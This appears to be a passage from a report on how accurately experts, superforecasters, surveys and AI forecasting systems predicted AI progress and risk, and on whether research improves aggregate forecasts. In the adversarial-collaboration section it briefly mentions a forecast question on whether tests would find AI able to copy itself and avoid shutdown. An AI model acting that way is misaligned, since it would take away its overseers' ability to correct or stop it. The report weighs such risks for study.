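From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which superforecasters and experts answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports 169 participants and 172 questions. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks and offered $2,000 to $10,000 per person, depending on engagement and accuracy. The lowest payment would have been about $42 an hour for someone who worked the minimum hours for 16 weeks.

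Participants in the four-stage tournament first forecast alone and then joined teams, where they exchanged arguments, revised their forecasts and wrote up the main reasons on each side. The organisers gave prizes for good written rationales. For dates after 2030, they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other experts and superforecasters will say.

Reciprocal scoring avoids waiting decades for outcomes, but it rewards research on other forecasters as well as on AI. In a post written with the institute, Hadshar reports that superforecasters outscored experts by better predicting other superforecasters' forecasts, possibly because they belong to a small community whose members often discuss forecasts.

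Weighting forecasts by this score would also change the aggregate substantially. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, but the median among the top fifth by reciprocal score was 0.088%. For AI experts the figures were 3% and 0.24%, though the top fifth of experts was only five people. Hadshar cites some evidence that high scorers are more accurate on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether they are more accurate about the end of the century.

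By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The table shows the probabilities that the two groups had given to four AI outcomes.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
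| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If we treat each row as a yes-or-no question, the experts' average Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82. Both are much worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. This comparison is harsh because it picks out the outcomes after they happened, and a sensible forecaster spreads probability over several possible scores. But both groups clearly expected progress on the Olympiad to be slower than it was. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues note in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the experts had expected an AI to win its first gold medal in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035.

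The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters. The experts' AI forecasts may therefore have been more accurate partly because of a general optimism about technology, as well as their knowledge of AI. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

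### Whether discussion improved the medians

The median XPT forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, roughly the difference between an average participant and one who does better than 84% of the others. But the medians did not beat a simple formula that extended the current trend, and there was only weak evidence that they beat the assumption that nothing would change. These formulas cost almost nothing to run. They did well partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly, so the result may not hold for AI questions alone.

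The gain of one standard deviation comes from combining forecasts. It does not show whether discussion helped, which would require comparing the medians before and after discussion. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers had hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead them to agree on good forecasts, but the two groups did not agree on the long-run questions. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months, despite the incentives to share their best arguments.

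Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, especially on distant questions where the outcome was unlikely to embarrass them. Those most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. If this explanation is right, more paid research on distant questions could make forecasters more confident without making the aggregate forecast more accurate.

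The discussion may also have been too slow and tiring to test what sharing can do. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one participant recalls spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details and had to rely on notes. Another commenter gives dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. Such high dropout would make even a comparison of early and late medians hard to interpret. If the experts who left had been more worried than those who stayed, the experts' median would have fallen even if nobody changed their mind.

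### Eight weeks on a single disagreement

In its next project, the institute spent more time on a single question, whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. In April and May 2023, it brought together 22 people who disagreed about the answer. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and other specialists who considered the risk serious.

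The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The organisers asked the sceptics to start with *Most Important Century*, an essay series by Holden Karnofsky, and related material on AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and both had to summarise the other's view. Most of the sceptics also attended three one-hour sessions where they could question AI risk specialists.

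The first two rows of the table come from Rosenberg and colleagues. We can calculate the other two from the averages and ranges they report for each group.

| Forecast of AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Median sceptic | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Median concerned participant | 25% | 20% |
| Mean of all 22 | 14.5% | 12.1% |
| Median of all 22 | 3.5% | 2.2% |

The most worried sceptic always gave a lower number than the least worried person in the other group, so the median of all 22 depends only on those two people's forecasts. The other 20 could have changed their forecasts by a lot without affecting it, as long as each stayed on their own side of the gap. A sponsor who reports only the overall median of a panel with two camps can therefore miss most of what its members learned.

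Some of the movement had little to do with the project. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after GPT-4's release, which they could have learned from the news. Lack of effort or understanding does not easily explain why the others moved so little, since participants each spent 25 to 100 hours on the project and could describe the opposing arguments well.

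### Why a changed forecast may not be a better one

Nobody can say yet whether these revisions made the forecasts more accurate. The main question concerns 2100, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* states that most of the shorter-term questions will resolve in 2030. The concerned group's move from 25% to 20% improved its expected Brier score by 0.0125 if the true chance of catastrophe is 10%, but worsened it by 0.0075 if the true chance is 30%. Agreement between the two groups would not have shown that accuracy had improved either, because they could have agreed on a wrong number.

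For a forecaster who interprets evidence correctly, the average squared change in her forecast equals the average improvement in her Brier score. In the first example in this report, where research moves a forecaster from 60% to either 80% or 20%, the average squared change is 2/3 × 0.2² + 1/3 × 0.4² = 0.08, the same as the improvement in her expected score. By this measure, a move of five percentage points corresponds to an improvement of 0.0025.

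The connection does not hold if she reacts to noise or is persuaded by a mistaken opponent, because she then changes her forecast more and may become less accurate. But a forecast that stays the same cannot become more accurate. The sceptics' median rose by only 0.02 percentage points, so their 80 hours of work made almost no difference to that median's Brier score, whatever happens by 2100.

The project also measured how much the participants expected to learn from nearer events. One of the most useful questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The participants' own forecasts implied that knowing the answer today would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, leaving about 95%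 of their disagreement in place.

### The AI Digest survey of 2025

Forecasts for the coming year can be tested sooner. AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter on AI, asked its readers and followers on X to predict AI progress by the end of 2025. Of the 421 respondents, 73% reported professional or academic experience in AI, though most of that group had five years or less. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the outcomes.

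| Question | When the survey began | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
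| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The FrontierMath median was almost exactly right, partly because two errors offset each other. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model it said had raised the top score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% too low among those made before the announcement and about 10% too high among those made afterwards. With the same respondents, a survey that opened a month earlier or later could have been much less accurate.

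The RE-Bench result is also less certain than it looks because it comes from one model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the test's seven tasks. If someone had tested another leading model and it had scored 1.3, the median forecast would have looked too low.

Forecasts about the effects of AI were less accurate. Three questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for cybersecurity, for model autonomy, and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The respondents' median probabilities were 60%, 65% and 30%, which give an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as the score from answering 50% to every question.

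The revenue forecast had the largest error, and a small amount of research would have corrected part of it. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date, and the correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the starting figure. The same growth from the correct figure would have given about $22 billion and closed two-fifths of the gap between the forecast and actual revenue. One person who had the up-to-date figure could have done little for the median by changing her own answer, but she could have improved hundreds of answers by sending the figure to the organisers before the survey opened.

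The rest of the error came from underestimating the growth rate. Many respondents who explained their revenue forecasts seem to have expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it almost quintupled.

Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. Only 58% of the revenue ranges contained the outcome, but the average over all seven questions in the table was 77%, so these respondents were not badly overconfident in general. We would expect this result if most people's uncertainty was reasonable but one surprise affected many of them at once.

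A few respondents did very well, including Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting and came third. But her answer had no more influence on the median than anyone else's, and the survey does not show how much research any respondent did for it.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

There has been one early test of forecasts from LEAP, the monthly panel that pays experts for each survey. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, LEAP asked experts to predict the top AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, so the 2026 question will resolve at 33% or higher, and AI reached the level predicted for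 2030 about five years early.

A reader pointed out in a comment below the article that this set contained only 15 problems, so each one is worth almost seven percentage points and the gap between 14% and 33% is about three problems. If we treat the problems as a random sample of similar ones, a score of 33% has a standard error of about 12 points. The forecast was still too low, but the size of the miss is weak evidence of how badly the experts misjudged AI progress.

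The same comment shows what a little private research could have found. When LEAP asked the question, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The published leaderboard showed only four models with the same low score, but a forecaster who looked at the results for each problem would have seen that a single model with their combined abilities could reach 20%.

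LEAP's question about METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI models can complete, is still open because it concerns the end of 2026.

Results from the XPT so far provide little support for LEAP's plan to use short-term accuracy as a guide to long-term forecasts. Participants' accuracy on the tournament's 38 resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks, so giving more weight to the most accurate participants would not have consistently raised or lowered the aggregate risk forecasts.

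Epoch AI found something similar in the AI Digest survey. People who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 did slightly worse on the benchmark questions than people who expected this later, but the difference was not statistically significant. Short-term accuracy may still become a useful guide after more questions resolve, especially if the later ones cover a period when the two views imply different outcomes.

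### Why the surveys cannot be ranked

The XPT offered participants thousands of dollars each, and they badly underestimated AI progress, while respondents to AI Digest's newsletter survey came close on several benchmarks. This doesn't show that the money was wasted, because XPT participants had to forecast up to three years ahead from 2022, whereas AI Digest's respondents forecast about one year ahead, after models had already improved a great deal. AI Digest's respondents might have missed by just as much if they had taken part in the XPT.

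The questions also differ. AI Digest gave its respondents recent scores and asked mainly for the value at the end of the year, while the published XPT results show the probability that each group gave to an outcome. A survey can also look more accurate because progress happened to be steady on the benchmark it used. AI Digest's respondents underestimated progress on Cybench and revenue but overestimated it on SWE-bench Verified, so a narrower set of questions could have made them look too pessimistic or too optimistic overall.

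Recruitment also affects how accurate a group of forecasters appears. LEAP chooses experts and superforecasters, while AI Digest's followers were probably more interested in rapid AI progress than most experts. If AI advances quickly in a given year, a group that expected rapid progress will look skilful.

An earlier test by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt is more useful because it compared several sources on the same benchmarks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises the results for 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters on the Hypermind website underestimated progress by the widest margins, while the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt's forecasts were better calibrated. This suggests knowledge of the field can help, but Steinhardt was one person, and the sources differed in other ways besides how much research they did.

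### Did published research move the forecasts?

A sponsor could fund public research instead of paying individual forecasters. Epoch AI publishes benchmark results and data on AI trends, METR publishes measurements of the length of tasks that AI models can complete, and the AI Futures Project publishes models of when AI might reach various levels of capability. No study appears to compare the accuracy of an aggregate forecast just before one of these releases with its accuracy just after. A rise in a forecast during the month of a release would be weak evidence on its own that the release caused it, because new AI models often come out in the same month.

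The closest evidence comes from OpenAI's announcement of new o3 scores during the AI Digest survey. After the announcement, the median forecast for FrontierMath rose from well below the eventual outcome to slightly above it. Later respondents may have differed from earlier ones, but the timing and size of the change make the announcement a likely cause.

The announced score also introduced an error because it came from OpenAI's internal tests. The question depended on Epoch AI's tests, which tend to give lower scores. Epoch AI's highest score for o3 was about 19%, compared with the 25% OpenAI had announced, so everyone who started from 25% started too high.

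Showing all respondents the newer SWE-bench Verified score from the start would probably have made the median forecast less accurate. The o3 announcement raised the top score from 55% to 71.7%, but the survey's organisers took several weeks to update the figure they showed. According to Epoch AI, some respondents with lower forecasts had reasoned from the old score. The old score had offset some of the respondents' excessive optimism about how quickly models would improve, and the median of 88% was still above the outcome of 80.9%.

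Published arguments have had much less visible effect than new results. In the project on existential risk, the sceptics' median forecast hardly changed after they read a long case for concern about AI. Rosenberg and colleagues found that sceptics generally gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps but expected to change their minds if someone demonstrated dangerous capabilities. The concerned participants expected to become less worried if tests had found no such capabilities by 2030. A published test result could therefore raise the sceptics' forecasts or lower the concerned participants' forecasts, and its effect on the aggregate would depend on which group was larger.

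LEAP's forecasts of data centre capacity are close to a published projection. The International Energy Agency projects that very large data centres will have a capacity of 62 to 108 gigawatts by the end of 2030. LEAP's median forecasts were 92 gigawatts for experts, 86 for superforecasters and 83 for the public. The forecasters may have relied on the agency's work or reached similar numbers from the same evidence. To find out which, LEAP would have to ask some panelists the question without mentioning the agency.

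Giving forecasters more information does not always make them more accurate. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) found that extra context had no effect on the accuracy of language models' forecasts, though people may respond differently.

### When everyone follows the same trend

If most forecasters extend the same published trend line, they will make the same error when the trend changes. Twenty forecasters who all buy one report would share its errors in the same way. Whether relying on the trend line makes the aggregate less accurate depends on how accurate the forecasters would have been without it.

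The XPT's medians did not beat a simple extrapolation, which suggests that trend lines deserve considerable weight. In the earlier example, twenty forecasters each have a mean squared error of 20, and their average has an error of 4.80. Suppose a trend line also has an error of 4.80, and that its error is unrelated to theirs. Each forecaster would minimise her own expected error by giving the line 81% of the weight. If all twenty do so, the error of their average falls from 4.80 to 3.30. The organiser could have reduced it to 2.40 by averaging their original forecasts and giving the line half the weight in the final forecast.

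The trend line can do harm if forecasters trust it too much. If its error is really 20 and everyone still gives it 81% of the weight, the error of the average rises to about 13.2, nearly three times what it was without the line. In practice, both the benefits and the harm are probably smaller, because many forecasters already look at past scores without being sent a trend line.

The AI Digest survey shows both problems. On revenue, many people seem to have assumed a familiar growth rate that turned out to be much too low. On Cybench, Epoch AI suspects that the median was too low partly because people did not extend the trend. Some respondents instead argued that the tasks were hard or that developers would avoid publishing high scores. These arguments also led to shared errors, so steering people away from trend data would not have made their errors independent.

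People sometimes make different forecasts from the same data. Some RE-Bench respondents based their forecasts on past rates of improvement but seem to have extrapolated them differently and reached different answers. Publishing the scores themselves could therefore preserve more variety in forecasts than publishing a single trend line, although some forecasters will extrapolate poorly.

Expert analysis can also be less accurate than the crowd's forecast. Epoch AI's review reports that its author predicted in May 2025 that the top FrontierMath score would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year, and even considered 75% a reasonable forecast. The author had good reasons, including the difficulty of the problems and simulations of future progress. The score reached 40.7%, close to the survey's median of 40%. If every respondent had adopted the author's view, the median would have been at least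 nine percentage points too high.

A survey could measure how much a published trend line shifts its aggregate forecast by showing the line to a random half of its respondents and comparing the two halves' medians. After the questions resolved, the organisers could check whether the line had moved the median in the right direction. They would need many questions on different kinds of progress to distinguish a useful trend line from one that was right by chance.

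## Automated research by AI forecasters

An AI forecaster is a program that uses a language model to estimate the probability of future events. Researchers can run the same program on the same questions with and without web search, repeat each run as often as they like, and measure what each run costs, none of which is usually possible with human forecasters.

### How an AI forecaster works

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater that answers yes-or-no questions in four steps.

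1. Ten copies of a language model research the question separately. Each copy chooses its own search terms, reads the results and uses them to decide what to search for next.
2. Each copy gives a probability, and the program averages the ten answers.
3. A supervisor, which is another copy of the model, looks for disagreements among the ten explanations and runs more searches to settle them. Its own estimate replaces the average only if it rates its confidence as high.
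4. The program recalibrates the result to correct the models' tendency to answer too close to 50%. It raises the odds to the power of about 1.73, which turns 60% into 67%. This is a form of extremizing.

Alur and colleagues tested these steps on 498 questions from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of AI forecasters. Its questions come from published data series, forecasting websites and prediction markets. A single run had a Brier score of 0.118, and averaging ten runs improved it to 0.114. The supervisor then improved it to 0.113, and recalibration improved it to 0.108. Recalibration adds no new facts, so an AI forecaster can become noticeably more accurate without doing more research.

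### Turning the search off

The table shows Brier scores for Alur and colleagues' system with search on and off. In the second and third tests, the system could not look up market prices.

| Questions | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| 498 from ForecastBench | 0.123 | 0.114 |
| 76 from ForecastBench that came from forecasting platforms | 0.116 | 0.085 |
| 64 live prediction markets, August 2025 | 0.361 | 0.100 |

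Search helped in all three tests, but by very different amounts. In the live test, the system without search did worse than always answering 50%. Its usual language model, OpenAI's o3, had training data only up to May 2024, so the system may have made confident guesses from information more than a year old. The markets in this test also closed within 11 days of the first forecasts, and the latest news matters most over such short periods.

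The quality of the search mattered too. On the main ForecastBench questions, a fixed set of three searches with the weaker of two search services improved the score by only about 0.001. Letting the model choose its own searches with the better service improved it by 0.009.

Earlier studies had found little or no benefit from search. Alur and colleagues attribute this to crude search methods and the common practice of showing models the market price, which already reflects much of the news. In June 2025, for example, Elon Musk announced that the AI model Grok 4 would come out just after 4 July, and the price of a contract on its release that year jumped to 95–99 cents. Finding the announcement would have helped a forecaster a lot, but very little if they could already see the price.

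### What more research costs

In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) compared models that did their own research with the same models reading a supplied summary. They used 1,417 questions from October 2025 that had resolved by the end of December. For each question, they had saved about 10,000 web pages in October, and the models could search only those pages.

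| Model | Brier score with its own research | Brier score with a supplied summary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.165 | 0.163 |

Only Opus 4.6 gained much from doing its own research. The comparison is imperfect because the summaries came from the live web rather than the saved pages, but it suggests that a sponsor should not expect every forecaster to use research time equally well.

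Researching each question took five or six minutes and cost between $0.14 with Grok and $0.55 with Opus. The $2,000 that pays for one week of human research in the earlier examples would pay for Opus to research more than 3,600 questions.

Spending more improved accuracy further. On 1,367 of the questions, one run of Opus scored 0.130. The average of two Opus runs, one Gemini run and one GPT-5.4 run scored 0.125, at a total cost of about $1.64 per question. Liptay and colleagues' best system cost $1.68 and scored 0.119. Part of its advantage may have come from methods other than research, such as correcting for known biases. They also warn that they may have fitted the system too closely to these questions.

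### Why the bot makers' survey does not isolate research

After Metaculus's Fall 2025 bot tournament, 39 bot makers answered a survey about their methods. Metaculus (2026) found a correlation of 0.42 between a bot's total score and the number of research providers it used, such as search services and news databases. Prize winners used an average of 1.75 providers, compared with 1.00 for the other respondents.

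The correlation doesn't show that adding a provider makes a bot more accurate. Winning bots also made about 28 calls to a language model per question, compared with 7 for the others, so a maker who paid for a second provider may also have paid for more forecasts to average. A total score also rewards bots for answering more questions. Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey* reports that three-quarters of the respondents had won prizes, so they were not typical entrants. With only 39 bots, the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.12 and 0.65.

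The correlation was weaker in the next survey. Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best* reports 0.19 for the Spring 2026 tournament, which is not statistically significant. Unlike the previous survey, it used the average score per question, so the two surveys' correlations are not directly comparable. The correlation between cost per question and score was 0.17, also not significant.

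These scores compare each bot with its rivals, so even a causal effect of research on them would be an individual gain. To isolate the effect of research, Metaculus could enter copies of one bot that differ only in their number of search providers and measure how much each copy improves the pooled forecast. Metaculus has run bots with different search providers over three seasons, and no provider had a consistent advantage.

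### Blending research with a market price

Alur and colleagues directly tested whether their system adds information to an aggregate. They used the system to make 1,610 forecasts, one at each of five dates in 322 prediction markets on politics, economics and technology, including AI. They then looked for the weighted average of the system's forecast and the market price that had the best Brier score.

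| Forecast | Weight in the blend | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| AIA Forecaster | 33% | 0.126 |
| Market price | 67% | 0.111 |
| Blend of the two | | 0.106 |

The system was less accurate than the market, but the blend was more accurate than either. Alur and colleagues scored the blend by predicting each outcome with weights fitted to the other questions. The gain over the market price is about 0.005, or 4%. The 95% interval for the system's weight runs from 12% to 47%.

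This is the right kind of test because a forecaster can improve an aggregate without being more accurate than the aggregate. If the system has weight w, the blend's Brier score is the weighted average of the two scores minus w(1 − w)D, where D is the average squared gap between the two forecasts. The scores in the table imply D is about 0.043, so the system and the market typically disagreed by about 21 percentage points.

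Giving the system a small weight improves the blend whenever D exceeds the difference between the two scores, which is 0.015 here. If the system had added random errors to the market price, its score would have been on average D worse than the market's, and the best weight would have been zero. If it had copied the price, D would have been zero and blending would have changed nothing.

The gain is less certain than it would be with 1,610 independent forecasts, because the five forecasts for each market share one outcome. Blending forecasts with the market price can also improve accuracy without any new research, for example by correcting prices that are consistently too high for unlikely events. To rule this out, one would have to compare the result with a blend of the price and the same system's forecasts made without search.

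Alur and colleagues made a similar comparison on the 76 platform questions by giving the model the market price. The price alone scored 0.096, where lower is better. The model scored 0.103 when it had the price but no search, and 0.075 when it had both. This suggests the improvement came from the research, though 76 questions is a small sample.

### When the answers leak

Most of these tests used questions that had already resolved, so the system could sometimes find the answer. A language model may have learned the outcome in training, or a search may return a page that has changed since the forecast date. When Alur and colleagues searched for information about the fashion company Tapestry's shares as of July 2024, the search service returned a price from July 2025.

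Leaks through search make research look more valuable than it is, because they help only the version of the system that can search. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of search results revealed later information. When they replaced the forecasts on the most suspicious ForecastBench questions with 50%, the score worsened only from 0.1159 to 0.1166, so leaks probably do not explain the benefit of search there.

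That check did not cover the 322 markets in the blending test, where a leaked answer would look like information the market lacked. If leaks revealed the answer to one question in thirteen and blending made no difference to the rest, that would be enough to produce the whole 0.005 gain. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, had seemed the most accurate on these markets until Alur and colleagues found that leaks affected 57% of the questions.

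Liptay and colleagues' saved pages prevent most leaks through search but not leaks through training. Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data runs to January 2026, still appeared to use knowledge from after October 2025. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) points out that forecasting future events avoids both problems. In the live test, which did this, the system scored 0.100 against the market's 0.111, but 64 markets are too few to establish a difference in accuracy.

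### How AI forecasters compare with people in 2026

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from forecasting platforms. The institute considers parity more likely than an AI lead because the systems' margins of error overlap substantially with the superforecasters'.

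Beating the superforecasters' ForecastBench score would itself be a milestone for AI. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that, in LEAP results published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected this by 2028 and the median expert by 2030. AI may reach the milestone earlier than both groups expected.

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the comparison uses forecasts the superforecasters made in July 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, while the AI systems have kept improving. The superforecasters and the AI systems have also answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. It acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time and plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026.

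Good Judgment also objects that ForecastBench shows some systems the market price. The forecasts of one model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The Copier Line* (2026) finds that, after allowing for 527 comparisons, no entry clearly beats a program that copies the market price. A system can rank highly by copying, but its forecasts then add nothing to the price, so a high rank alone doesn't show that AI research improves aggregates.

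In spring 2026, Metaculus compared the pooled forecasts of ten professional forecasters with those of ten leading bots on the same 99 questions. The bots scored −1.25, where zero would mean that the two teams were equally accurate. The 95% interval runs from −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals' narrow lead could be due to chance. A year earlier, the bots had scored −20.03.

Individually, nine of the ten Pros still beat every bot. The team scores were much closer, which suggests the bots gained more from pooling. Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* adds that Metaculus Pros are not the same people as its superforecasters, so this result does not settle the institute's claim.

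None of these comparisons appears to give a separate score for AI questions. Metaculus included some, but its 99 questions could come from 17 subject areas. An even spread would give about six per area, far too few to show whether people or bots are better at forecasting AI.

### The same models reading the same pages

Research done by AI is now cheap enough for every forecaster to use, but a crowd that relies on it may become less varied. Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) tested this in a randomized experiment with 991 people. Some could consult an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, while a control group had a weaker model that gave no numerical forecasts. According to Metaculus, the assistant improved individual accuracy by 24% to 28%.

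Both versions of the assistant helped, although one gave good forecasting advice and the other was deliberately overconfident and ignored base rates. There was no consistent evidence that the advice made the crowd less accurate by making forecasts more alike. However, the experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because today's models are much better and people may follow them more closely.

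In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 resolved Metaculus questions without letting them search. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. By the earlier formula, the three together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

This figure overstates how many mistakes the models share, because any two forecasters' errors depend on the same outcome. Suppose two people forecast coin tosses by independently picking random numbers, typically 20 points away from 50%. Their forecasts are unrelated, but their errors have a correlation of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86, because both forecasts tend to be too low when a coin lands heads. A high correlation means that averaging will not help much, but it doesn't show that more varied models would do better.

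Spiro also found that all three models gave "yes" too high a probability, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Averaging their forecasts would not remove this shared bias, but an organiser could correct for it after seeing enough results.

Newer models may be even more alike. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites research from 2025 in which more capable models had more strongly correlated errors. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues found that GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave very similar forecasts on 113 Metaculus questions. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate of the five models they tested, but its forecasts differed more from the others. Removing it from the best combination of five forecasts lowered the score by 1.7 points on Metaculus's scale, while removing GPT-5 or Gemini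 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. The sample is small and these figures have no confidence intervals.

Running one model repeatedly has the same limitation. Liptay and colleagues ran Opus 4.6 eight times on each of 200 questions they had chosen for their difficulty. On 89 of them, all eight forecasts were on the wrong side of 50%, so their average was too. Some of these outcomes may have been unlikely.

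More searching does not always correct a shared mistake. In one question, Liptay and colleagues asked whether Brazil's lower house would pass a long-delayed recycling bill by the end of 2025. Opus made 17 searches, none of them about COP30, the climate summit Brazil was about to host, and gave the bill a 30% chance. In a second run, it found information about the summit but still gave only 35%. The bill passed 12 days before the summit opened.

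Alur and colleagues' blending test roughly indicates how much weight AI research should get. With one-third of the weight on their system, the Brier score improved from 0.111 to 0.106. By the same formula, the gain disappears once the system has about two-thirds of the weight. If traders all adopted the system's forecasts, the score would worsen to 0.126, even though any trader less accurate than the system would improve her own forecasts by copying it.

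As with a purchased report, a forecasting website could reduce this risk by counting the AI forecast only once in the pool and limiting its weight. Adding more bots does not make up for a lack of variety. In Metaculus's spring tournament, teams of two to ten leading bots performed about equally well, and larger teams did worse as weaker bots joined.
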